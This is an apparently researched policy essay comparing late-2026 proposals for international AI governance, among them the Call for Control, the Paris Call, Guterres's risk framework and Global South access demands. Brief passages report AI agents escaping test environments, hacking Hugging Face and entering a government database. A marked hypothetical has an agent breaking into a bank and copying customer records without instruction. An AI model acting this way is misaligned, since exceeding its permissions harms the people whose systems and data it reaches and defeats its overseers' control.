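The appeal stayed open to other leaders, and by 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News story. The figure came from the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, who did not name the twelve newcomers. The 32 states are about a sixth of the UN's members. If they had all voted for a drafting mandate, and turnout had matched that of the 2019 cybercrime vote, they would have needed 38 more votes to win.

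These governments might not all have voted for a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Finland, Norway, Canada and Australia opposed the mandate for the cybercrime treaty, and a government willing to explore an institution may still not want the Assembly to start writing a treaty whose contents nobody can predict.

Which states have not signed matters more than how many have. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), though some of them may be among the twelve newcomers. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so an institution without those two governments would have little to verify unless the companies chose to cooperate.

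The Call got some attention later in the year. The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. The Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, but her government had launched the Call, so she had a strong reason to see it that way. The organisers had not planned for a negotiated outcome.

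### Türkiye's convention and Singapore's question

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye went furthest. In the general debate on 22 September, he said a "common international legal framework for AI" was long overdue and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention on the subject (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). A convention is a treaty, so Erdoğan specified the legal form, which Nkosi had left open. No UN body was drafting such a convention at the time.

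Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, gave a fuller argument four days later but was more cautious in what he asked for. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he asked the Assembly to consider every option, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". The headline calls this a proposal, but Balakrishnan only listed it as an option. He sounded just as tentative at the Asia Society, a policy institute in New York, where he asked, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?" and pointed to the treaties on the law of the sea and climate change as examples (*Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks*, IANS report carried by Prokerala, 2026).

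A framework convention sets general duties and creates institutions, but leaves the details to later agreements. In the 1992 climate convention, for example, governments agreed to a broad aim, emissions reporting and a yearly conference, then negotiated specific targets later. An AI convention might require each state to have frontier models tested and to report serious incidents, with a later protocol specifying which tests to use and which incidents to report. This approach would suit governments that agree on the danger but haven't yet agreed on the rules.

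Balakrishnan added that the world may need an institution to do for AI some of what the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency do in their fields. The telecommunication union's technical standards are mostly voluntary, and companies follow them because equipment that can't connect to anyone else's is useless. The atomic agency sends inspectors to check that governments haven't diverted nuclear material to weapons. But Balakrishnan mentioned both as bodies that set common technical standards, so his reference to the atomic agency is not good evidence that Singapore wanted inspectors.

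He wanted the rules to require rigorous testing before deployment, set clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and provide ways to intervene when they misbehave. He was concerned about loss of control, misuse by people seeking biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and political and economic disruption. He also said that a lasting arrangement must give every state a meaningful stake, including those without the most advanced models or the most money, which is close to what Lamola wanted for Africa.

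This was a change of emphasis for Singapore. A year earlier, in a statement on AI and international security, the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) had backed an existing process on responsible military AI and the regional work of Southeast Asian states.

### Why a treaty might be worth the trouble

The case for binding law starts from competition. A company that takes the time to test carefully can lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. Governments face a similar pressure, since strict rules at home may drive the industry abroad. Companies and governments might be willing to be careful if they knew their competitors would be too, but a voluntary pledge gives little assurance of this because anyone can abandon it as soon as it puts them at a disadvantage.

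A treaty is harder to abandon than a non-binding commitment. States that join write its duties into their own law, where regulators and courts can enforce them. A state that wants to leave usually has to give notice, which warns the others. At present, a country like South Africa can only express concern when a foreign developer's government neglects its duties. A treaty would also give it legal grounds to complain.

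Balakrishnan came close to this argument. He thought it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, given "the superpower rivalry and the huge financial incentives" for companies that already have frontier models. Those pressures also make voluntary restraint unreliable. He compared the rules he wanted to traffic lights, which mean the same thing in New York, Beijing, Moscow and Singapore.

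The traffic comparison makes the problem look easier than it is. Drivers stop at red lights partly because they might die if they don't. A developer that skips a safety test may well gain by it, while people in other countries bear much of the risk. This is more like dumping waste into a river that flows across a border. If that is right, the case for binding law is stronger than Balakrishnan made it sound, but shared understanding won't be enough, and someone will have to catch companies that break the rules.

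He also told the Assembly that rules "do not stop us or slow us down". This is doubtful for the companies, because a useful test must be able to delay a release. It is more plausible for countries that mostly use AI rather than build it, like Singapore and South Africa, where a hospital or bank may adopt a model sooner if it trusts the people who checked it.

### Slow drafting, absent powers and secret models

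An AI treaty that took as long to draft as the cybercrime convention could easily regulate models that nobody uses any more. A framework convention is meant to reduce that risk, and such treaties have a more encouraging record. In December 1990 the General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate the climate convention, and governments had a text by May 1992. States agreed on a general convention to protect the ozone layer in 1985 and added specific limits on harmful chemicals in 1987. But the climate talks went quickly partly because governments put off deciding who would cut emissions and by how much, and they have argued about it ever since. Balakrishnan's other example, the law of the sea convention, is worse for his case because it took nine years to negotiate and another twelve to come into force.

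A better answer from supporters of the Call is that companies could admit independent testers and governments could share incident reports while diplomats discuss an institution. This would also give the diplomats some experience to draw on in writing a treaty.

The absence of the leading AI powers is a harder problem. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) pointed out the day after the launch that both the United States and China were missing. President Trump had said he would not stifle AI's growth. Balakrishnan replied that the UN at least offers a forum where countries of different sizes and technological abilities can take part. This is true, but it explains why Singapore would want to join better than why the United States would.

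A more practical reply is that companies want to sell their models in many countries. If the European Union, Canada, Australia and the other signatories all required the same independent test, an American developer would have to pass it or give up those markets. The requirement would not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use or sells only at home. The law of the sea also offers some hope, since the United States never joined that treaty but accepts much of it as customary law. However, the United States has a large navy and benefits from free passage at sea. It's less obvious what the country would gain from rules on testing AI, unless an accident changed its view.

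Verification may be the most difficult part. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, and enrichment plants are hard to hide. An AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes and run in another country. A company could also show inspectors one version and use another.

Training a leading model is easier to notice because it takes many thousands of specialised chips, made by a few manufacturers, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could count the chips and check the power supply to learn whether somebody could be training a large model, but they would need much closer access to learn what kind. Researchers have suggested ways to check this without exposing trade secrets, though no treaty yet relies on them. These inspections also become less effective as developers learn to train capable models with fewer chips.

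Balakrishnan told the Asia Society audience that anyone who claims absolute control of an AI's kill switch, even its creator, "is fooling you". If he is right, an international institution could confirm that a company had followed the agreed procedures, but it could not guarantee that the model was safe. Its inspections would still be useful, just as aviation inspections are useful without guaranteeing that an aircraft will never crash.

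### The Paris Call

A second group of governments chose to work directly with the companies. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Call for Control among the efforts that laid the groundwork for it.

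The developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publishing results in a standard format unless the results are sensitive. They also promised to share information on serious incidents, comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and have ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This partly closes the gap left by testing before deployment. The developers acknowledged the danger of users removing safeguards from models that anyone can download, but they also wanted to keep the benefits of publishing such models.

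The Paris Call is weaker on institutions than the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. Its signatories proposed no treaty or new UN body. They left oversight to national authorities and agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. Without shared limits on risk, two companies could run the same test, publish the same worrying result and make opposite decisions about release.

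The first six states to sign were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, all of which except France had signed the Call for Control at its launch. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, as did research groups such as LawZero and SaferAI, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the states, but lists nine companies. By 20 November, 17 states and ten developers had signed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

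South Africa is not among the nine states that the Dutch government named. UN News later reported a total of 17 without naming them, so South Africa could be one of the eight that followed, but there is no evidence that it is. The Paris text also has little to attract a government that wants money for its own AI capacity. It mentions making evaluation methods and results more accessible to countries in different regions, but includes no promise of investment.

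The Paris Call weakens the argument that the absent powers will always stay away. Britain, France and Japan were all missing from the Call for Control in September, but by November all three had accepted common evaluation and incident reporting. However, the text they accepted leaves authority with national governments.

### Did anyone back South Africa's request?

No government is known to have endorsed Nkosi's request itself. Jahangir and Hendrix reviewed what eleven governments, including South Africa's, had said about AI at the UN, and they describe no support for the kind of General Assembly commitment he wanted. They do not mention his request, and they take South Africa's position from Lamola's speech. Channel Africa's round-up covers Singapore, Türkiye and Britain as well as South Africa, each with its own idea.

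The dates also make it unlikely that the others were responding to him. Finland and Norway launched their appeal the day before his interview appeared, and Erdoğan spoke the day it appeared. Balakrishnan spoke later, but reports of his remarks do not connect them with South Africa. The proposals also differed in what they asked of states.

| Proposal | What states would do | New institution | Legal form |
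|---|---|---|---|
| Nkosi's request | Commit, through the Assembly, to developing a framework | None mentioned | Left open |
| Call for Control | Explore an institution, coordinate standards, share incident reports | Yes, as a possibility | Left open |
| Türkiye | Move faster towards a UN convention | None reported | Treaty |
| Singapore | Explore all options, including a framework convention | Yes, as a possibility | Possibly a treaty |
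| Paris Call | Build a common evaluation framework with companies | None | Political declaration |

Two other leaders took positions close to parts of South Africa's request. Mottley told the Assembly that AI must have rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape", which fits South Africa's preference for a body where all states have a vote. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, also wanted a global agreement on AI but planned to seek it during Britain's presidency of the G20.

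Governments normally show support at the UN by co-sponsoring a draft, and Nkosi had not offered one, so the lack of endorsements is weak evidence that other states disliked the idea. Most may never have heard of it, since it appeared in one interview with South Africa's own news agency. South Africa was in a position to ask Norway and Spain for support. Both had signed the Call for Control, and they were two of its three partners in the plan for an inequality panel. South African diplomats were already working with them that week on a text for the Assembly.

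## A common framework that is not a treaty: the Secretary-General's proposal

UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave his final address to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the day SAnews published Nkosi's interview. Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, reports that he urged world leaders to regulate AI, but his actual proposal was milder. He wanted countries to work toward a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework backed by independent oversight, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Guterres described the framework he wanted, which Nkosi had not done when asking states to promise one, but no state had promised to adopt it. There is no sign that either man was responding to the other.

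### What Guterres proposed

Guterres had been working towards this all year. At an AI summit in India in February, he argued that if countries agreed on how to test AI, a start-up in New Delhi could sell worldwide with more confidence because "safety can travel with technology" (The Statesman, *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance*). In July he asked governments to adopt common approaches to testing and risk management (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026).

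By 23 November, when the Secretary-General spoke at the Bridgetown summit, the framework had six components, according to a UN News story on allAfrica (2026). Countries would share safety measures, test models in similar ways, and agree on safeguards and standards. The framework would also set minimum requirements for transparency, outside evaluation and oversight of the most advanced models, and it would help every country apply the other components.

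Common testing may be the most useful of these. Two laboratories could reach opposite verdicts on the same model because one gave it ten attempts to break into a network and the other gave it a thousand. If both used the same practice network, number of attempts and definition of success, a government that had never tested a model could still compare their results.

Before the summit, Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," and described it as something countries can use to build their own national AI safety infrastructure, Global Issues reports. That infrastructure might include a testing laboratory, an office that receives incident reports, and a law that gives the office some power. Each government would decide how much of the UN's framework to follow. NIST, the American standards agency, published a guide for companies with a similar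 name in 2023, and it is also voluntary.

"Independent oversight" is harder to reconcile with Gill's description. An overseer normally has some power over those it oversees, but a framework that isn't regulation gives no one that power. Guterres may have meant that outside experts would examine advanced models and publish their findings, and that governments would then decide what to do. It isn't clear who these experts would be. The UN's Scientific Panel assesses evidence but does not test models, and the national institutes that do test them answer to their own governments.

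The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes Guterres as asking states to develop the framework "within the next year", which means by November 2027. Later the same day he asked them only to "begin discussions". A year is not much time for six subjects, although the Assembly set up the two AI bodies promised in the Global Digital Compact in less time. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor, whom states had not yet selected when Guterres spoke, would have to lead the work for nearly eleven of the twelve months.

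### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados jointly hosted the summit, which took place partly online. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report, puts attendance at more than 250 delegates from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society. Before the summit, the organisers expected ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts. They left military uses of AI off the agenda, which probably made it easier for the United States and China to send people.

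UN News and Xinhua did not name South Africa among the participants, but they named only a handful of the delegates, so it may have sent someone.

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity instead of a negotiated text. According to Xinhua, it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, broadly the developing countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Barbados and its neighbours could then share hardware that none of them would fully use alone.

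This is fairly close to the investment that Ramaphosa asked for at the BRICS summit, but Xinhua mentions no sums or deadline. It is also unclear which governments, if any, formally endorsed the Call to Action.

Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, said that small states often get no chance to contribute to rules that affect them. She also argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. This is a better argument than a plain appeal to fairness because it gives richer countries a reason of their own to help. Criminals who take over badly protected computers in one country can use them to attack another.

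At the summit, someone asked Mottley whether a leading AI company should have to pay for the damage if its AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a Barbadian bank. The questioner also asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. Mottley said yes to both, and added that a buyer's ability to stop using the product "has to be a condition of the sale".

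Some American politicians wanted a similar power. Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) describes a push in July to let the US government quickly order companies to turn off AI tools that may threaten the public. The US government can send such an order to companies on its own territory, while Barbados would mostly have to rely on its contracts with them. A contractual switch could cut off a service that runs on the developer's own computers, but it would not stop a model that somebody had already downloaded or an agent that a customer in another country had started.

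### An AI agent breaks into a bank

The bank that Mottley discussed is a useful test of what the framework could do. Imagine that a Barbadian hotel group uses a foreign company's agent to match its bookings with its bank payments. When the agent can't get a record it needs, it finds a flaw in the bank's login page and breaks in, though nobody told it to. It copies the records of nine thousand customers and finishes the job.

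*AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds* (Joseph, 2026) reported in November that Barbados's financial regulators had found no measurable evidence that AI posed a systemic risk to its financial system, although they wanted closer monitoring. One break-in would not refute that finding, but it would be more worrying if several banks had bought the same login software.

If the framework worked well, it could have helped before the break-in. The developer would have put the agent through a common test of whether it stays within its permissions, and an independent laboratory would have checked the result. The central bank could then have told banks not to let the agent access customer accounts. But suppose the test missed the problem, and the agent had tried the same trick on an Estonian bank in the spring and failed. Guterres wants more transparency about near misses like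 this, as well as about serious incidents. If the developer had reported it, the Barbadian bank would have had months to fix its login page.

After the break-in, Barbados could describe the incident in terms that other governments also use, and those governments could check whether the agent had done anything similar in their countries. A foreign laboratory could copy the login page onto a closed network and test the agent on it, which Barbados might not have the engineers or computers to do.

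The developer then releases a fix, and the laboratory confirms that it works in English. A Caribbean team tests it with instructions in Bajan, the local creole, and finds that the agent ignores the new restriction. This last step is invented, but in a brief published the day before the summit, the Scientific Panel reported that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including Caribbean creoles. A laboratory in London or San Francisco would probably not have thought to run the Bajan test, and Barbados might not have been able to afford it without outside support.

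Barbados would get a diagnosis it could not have made alone, and perhaps a warning. But all of this would depend on other people's goodwill. The developer could skip the test, keep quiet about Estonia, turn the laboratory away and go on selling the agent. The framework would not oblige the developer's home government to investigate, and nobody would have to compensate the bank's customers or pay for the Caribbean team.

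Barbados could make some of these steps compulsory at home, for example with a law that lets banks connect only to agents that have passed the common test. This is the kind of national system that Gill had in mind. However, Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a developer that disliked the law could stop selling there.

### Is a voluntary start good enough?

The main advantage of a non-binding framework is speed. Governments can agree to it without parliamentary ratification, and they can revise a test as soon as newer models make it outdated. The United States and China could also use parts of it without accepting any UN authority over their companies. That matters because major powers increasingly bypassed the UN during Guterres's ten years in office, according to CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026).

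Voluntary cooperation on AI has already produced some results without a treaty. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits the summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 with an international scientific report on AI safety and a set of safety commitments by leading developers.

Financial regulation offers a stronger precedent. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, publishes standards against money laundering that are not a treaty. It also inspects countries and lists those that fall short, and banks treat the listed countries as riskier to deal with. South Africa was on its "grey list" from February 2023 until October 2025 and changed its laws to get off it. Barbados was on the list for four years. Both governments therefore know that a non-binding standard can hurt countries that fall short of it. But this one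 hurt them because it carried a penalty, and Guterres has not proposed one for AI developers.

This is the main objection to his plan, and he had made a similar point a week before he addressed the Assembly. On 16 September he warned that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A common framework would make voluntary safety measures less isolated, and independent evaluators could verify them. The measures would still be unevenly applied, because the developers most willing to cut corners would also be the most likely to stay out of the framework.

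American technology executives had already agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety at a meeting with President Trump in September, and The Express Tribune says US regulators are unlikely to intervene. Another voluntary code would add little for these companies unless it let outsiders check what they do.

President Macron argued in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets. If large economies set the same condition for the UN framework, it could become difficult to ignore without ever becoming a treaty. The voluntary start therefore seems reasonable, but mainly as a text for governments to write into their own laws. If few governments did so, the framework would have the least effect on the developers that most needed it.

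### Hiroshima and the G20

States would not have to write the framework from scratch. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, propose that the UN assemble a common safety baseline from existing texts. The two led the discussions on safe AI at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. One of the texts they recommend is the code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started in 2023 when it chaired the G7, a group of seven rich democracies.

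The G7 agreed on the code that October, after about five months. Developers that follow it test their models for risks before and after release, publish what the models can and can't do, and work towards sharing information about incidents. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published companies' answers to a standard set of questions about how they do this. Readers can compare the companies' answers, but the OECD does not check whether they are true. Guterres's framework would add independent evaluation, as well as help for countries that can't yet test models.

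The Hiroshima Process also shows why South Africa might prefer a slower route. Seven governments and the European Union wrote the text, and other countries could support it only after it was written. South Africa's foreign minister wanted Africa to help shape the rules.

Burnham planned to seek a global agreement on AI when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, but few details are public. G20 leaders endorsed similar principles in 2019, in a short, non-binding list for trustworthy AI that drew on the OECD's. The G20's great advantage is that its members include the United States, China, India, South Africa and the African Union. But it works by consensus, so any member could weaken or block the agreement. Barbados and most other small states are not members.

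South Africa also has its own reason not to depend on the G20. In November 2025, Trump said he would not invite the country to the 2026 summit, which the United States was to host. No host can keep a member state out of the General Assembly in this way.

### Would the framework satisfy Nkosi?

Guterres works for the UN's member states and cannot commit them to anything. Neither his call in Bridgetown nor the Call to Action was the statement Nkosi wanted, because neither came from the Assembly. But Guterres supplied a rough list of contents and a date, which Nkosi had not. An Assembly resolution in which states undertook to develop the AI Risk Management Framework by November 2027 would meet Nkosi's request in full, because he never asked for a treaty. A resolution that only "took note" of the proposal would not meet it, because states would have promised nothing.

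Guterres's deadline would not be a problem either. It falls two months after the 81st session ends in September 2027, but Nkosi wanted states only to promise the framework in this session, and they could finish it in the next one.

The framework would satisfy Ramaphosa less well. It covers the independent evaluation he wanted and some of the help for developing countries, but not the mandatory incident reporting or the government authority over AI companies that he also called for. South Africa could impose both at home, but it could not make an American or Chinese developer report an accident that happened abroad.

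## Governments that put access and national choice first

To pass a resolution on AI, South Africa would need the votes of many governments that have no leading AI company and fear that safety rules could prevent them from getting one. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the general debate, compared with only five delegations raising it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Several speakers from Asia and Africa worried more about a few countries and companies controlling AI than about humans losing control of it. They mostly wanted a say in the rules and the means to build and use AI themselves.

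### Six governments, six complaints

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council on 23 September that his government took calls to pace frontier AI seriously. Pacing means slowing the development of the most capable models so that safety work can keep up. But he added that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", Jahangir and Hendrix report. He feared that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control who gets the technology.

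Dar's warning is a strong objection to restricting chips and a much weaker one to limiting capability. If governments agreed that nobody may train a model above a certain level of capability, developers below that level could carry on until they reached it, so a Pakistani company would gain on the leaders while the leaders waited. If governments instead restricted sales of advanced chips, companies that already own hundreds of thousands could go on using them, while a country with almost none could not buy enough to catch up.

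India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models and deciding how to use them. National choice is easier to defend for using AI than for developing it. Whether India lets software mark school exams mostly affects Indians, but a model that helps somebody engineer a virus could harm people in any country. States already accept limits on national choice in nuclear power. Each country can decide whether to use it, but members of a 1986 convention must warn others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders. Jaishankar's statement doesn't rule out a similar duty for AI.

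India had already made access the theme of its AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The summit's declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), ties the promise of AI to sharing its benefits with all of humanity. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, an opinion article in The Pioneer, MK (2026) urged India to go further on safety and propose a temporary pause that outsiders could verify. MK argued that the pause should come with wider access, public computing and systems in local languages, because a pause alone "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy".

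Nigeria's objection was blunter. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," said Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement on 24 September. He accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but said it could also transform healthcare, education and farming. The objection is serious because delay can also harm people. If an AI tool could help nurses recognise sepsis in clinics without a doctor, patients might die while the tool awaited approval, and their deaths would not appear in any incident report.

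Still, "paranoia" was an odd word to choose that week. The UN's Scientific Panel had just described how OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The day before Shettima spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Nigeria probably has fewer people guarding its government databases than Australia does.

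Prime Minister Tarique Rahman of Bangladesh and his Congolese counterpart, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, both said the existing digital divide must not turn into an AI divide, or an "intelligence divide" in Suminwa's phrase. Such a gap could keep widening. For example, a firm in Dhaka that keeps accounts for foreign clients might lose them to a rival with better AI, and would then have less money to buy AI.

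Rahman asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Suminwa backed the Global Dialogue and a proposed capacity-building fund that is part of Guterres's plans. She also linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which gives it some bargaining power that Bangladesh lacks. That power may be less than it seems, because most cobalt goes into batteries and a shortage would affect carmakers before chipmakers.

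Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, objected to the Global South becoming merely "a destination for data centres while decisions about AI are made elsewhere", Channel Africa reports. Malaysia is one of Southeast Asia's main hosts of data centres. A host supplies land, water and a lot of electricity, and gets few permanent jobs in return. But the machines are subject to its laws, so Malaysia could require their operators to report incidents or to set aside computing time for local universities. If it asked for too much, the next data centre might go to Thailand. Malaysia therefore has its own reason to want common rules, which would stop companies from using competition between hosts to get better terms.

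### China's offer

China also presents itself as a champion of access, although its companies build some of the best models. Vice-President Han Zheng told the Assembly that countries should "narrow the digital divide and promote development that is universally beneficial". President Xi Jinping had gone further at the BRICS summit on 13 September, urging countries to speed up the creation of a global system for governing AI, according to RIA Novosti's *Си Цзиньпин призвал ускорить создание глобальной системы управления ИИ* (2026). Of the two leading AI powers, China came much closer to what Nkosi would request. The Center on International Cooperation notes that in the Security Council on 23 September, the American representative warned against a drift toward global governance and China took the opposite side.

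It is less clear which institution China wants to run such a system. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supported talks within the UN about an international body to govern AI. Since then Beijing has set up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has nearly thirty member countries, about as many as had signed the Call for Control by November. Xi invited the BRICS countries to join it, according to *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S.*, the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's summary of a Japan Times story.

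Joining the body Beijing founded might bring a country such as Bangladesh Chinese models and training well before the UN could offer anything similar. But because Beijing founded it, the body would have trouble persuading outsiders that it could judge Chinese models impartially. It also leaves out most of the UN's members, who would have no vote on any standards it adopted.

Xi also made BRICS a more practical offer. China would lead an open-source AI community, support joint work on large language models, and hold seminars and training courses, according to *AI To Smart Manufacturing* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. China contrasts open-source models, which anyone can download, with closed American ones, and criticises countries that use blacklists and technology curbs. It has an obvious interest in making these arguments because American export rules limit the chips it can buy.

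The offer could still be valuable. A university in Dhaka that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it even if relations with Beijing worsen, whereas a foreign company can cancel a subscription. But the university can't be sure of getting the next model. According to the same BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform summary, official commentary indicated that China should restrict access to the most powerful features of AI models. There may be good safety reasons for that, but China too would then control who gets access.

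China and the United States also reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. It is better for rivals to talk about accidents than not to, but Mottley and Lamola had reason to dislike this kind of arrangement, since other governments might learn only what the two countries chose to share.

### What BRICS agreed

BRICS has eleven members, including China, India and South Africa, and adopts declarations by consensus. Its texts are therefore a fair guide to what governments with quite different views of AI will accept. Its leaders adopted the New Delhi Declaration on 12 September, after negotiating over differences between Iran and the United Arab Emirates on the conflict in West Asia (Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026)).

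According to *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026), a Xinhua report, BRICS leaders recognised that AI presents "immense opportunities" for economic growth and sustainable development. They called for international cooperation to make AI accessible, safe, secure, inclusive and reliable. MK complained that this call treated safety as one item in a list and did not restrain the development of frontier models.

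*BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)*, published by El Ciudadano (2026), upholds the UN's central role in the international system. It also calls for developing countries, especially those in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, to participate more in global decision-making. These commitments are general and would apply to trade or health as much as to AI.

The declaration from the July 2025 BRICS summit in Rio called for a joint global effort to establish a system of AI governance that would reduce risks and meet the needs of all countries, according to TASS's *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations*. In a separate statement on AI, BRICS leaders warned against rules that conflict from one country to the next and wanted developing countries to have fair access to data. In September 2025, the foreign ministers called for AI governance under the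 UN. They also recommitted to carrying out the leaders' AI statement, according to the official text from BRICS (2025).

The 2025 texts promised to build a global system under the UN, which is close to what Nkosi wanted. On this point they were more useful to South Africa than the New Delhi Declaration, whose wording on the UN is general. BRICS may still have favoured the idea, since its foreign ministers still supported the leaders' AI statement at their May 2026 meeting.

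The New Delhi Declaration does not appear to have taken up Ramaphosa's mechanism for evaluating AI. Accounts of its passages on AI mention neither the mechanism nor mandatory incident reports. This may be because the leaders adopted the declaration on the Saturday, the day before Ramaphosa made his proposal on the Sunday. Governments had probably settled much of the wording months earlier. The foreign ministers had used similar language about growth, development and access in May, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. South African diplomats may have pressed for the mechanism during the drafting, but if so, they seem to have failed.

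The declaration did not explicitly endorse Xi's open-source community either. But China will host the next summit, in 2027, and can put its plan on the agenda, while South Africa will have to persuade others to discuss the mechanism. Members of the BRICS parliaments backed equitable access to AI for the Global South when they met in New Delhi on 27 October, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026).

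Another part of the declaration is more promising for South Africa. SAnews' *BRICS to strengthen cooperation in ICTs* (2026) quotes the leaders' call for "globally interoperable common rules and standards" to keep technology supply chains secure. The leaders also welcomed a new UN mechanism on the security of information technology, while insisting on respect for each country's sovereignty. BRICS governments, including India's, evidently think national choice is compatible with some common rules.

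### Do safety duties favour those already ahead?

Most of these complaints rest on the argument that if everyone must meet the same safety duties, the countries and companies already ahead will stay there. Testing a model, protecting it from theft and reporting on it all take money and expertise, and few countries have enough of either.

The concern about compliance costs is justified, and it matters more because much of the cost is the same for large and small developers. If the required tests, security and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with sales of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them. A start-up in Lagos with sales of $40 million would spend half, and its investors would probably push it to move into another business.

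The claim about scarcity is also true, though what is scarce varies by country. India has many engineers but fewer advanced chips than it would like, while Barbados is short of both. A country with enough money can buy chips fairly quickly if the seller's government allows it, but experienced testers take years to train, and foreign companies can then hire them away.

But equal duties would not necessarily shut these countries out. A duty to test frontier models burdens only developers who are trying to build one, and no company in Bangladesh or DR Congo is close. The duty would affect those countries indirectly if developers raised prices, released models late in small markets or stopped publishing them for download. But they would also get safer versions of systems that their banks and hospitals were going to use anyway. India has more at stake because it wants strong models of its own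 and might reach a frontier threshold within a few years.

Governments could therefore answer much of the objection by placing the heaviest duties only on developers of the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act does roughly this. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) calculations, and it imposes extra duties on the developers of such models. The start-up in Lagos would be well below that threshold, though more newcomers will cross it as computing gets cheaper.

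Latecomers might then ask for extra time. The 1987 protocol on the ozone layer gave developing countries ten more years to meet its limits on harmful chemicals. But money seems to have mattered more than time to China and India, which stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help pay for the change.

Extra time to comply would also be a bad concession for dangerous AI. A country that made a small amount of an ozone-destroying chemical did little damage, but a single model without safeguards could help somebody cause a pandemic. It would be safer to hold a newcomer's frontier model to the same standard as everyone else's and help pay for the tests.

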